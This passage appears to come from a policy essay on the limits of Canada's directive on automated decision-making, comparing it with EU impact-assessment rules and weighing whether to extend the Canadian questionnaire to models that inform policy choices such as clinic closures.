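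But the directive covers only decisions about individual clients, so it doesn't apply to a model that ranks clinics for closure, even if the closures leave many people without a doctor. It also gives the public no general right to comment before a system starts, and it doesn't bind the provinces, which run most of Canada's health care. The EU's impact assessments have similar limits. The GDPR requires one only when processing personal data poses a high risk, and the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights applies only to high-risk systems.

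Canada could extend its questionnaire to models that help officials choose between policies. Departments use spreadsheets for that purpose every day, so the duty to complete the questionnaire would need a limit. It might apply only when a minister cites a model's results as a reason for a decision, although ministers could then avoid it by not mentioning the model.
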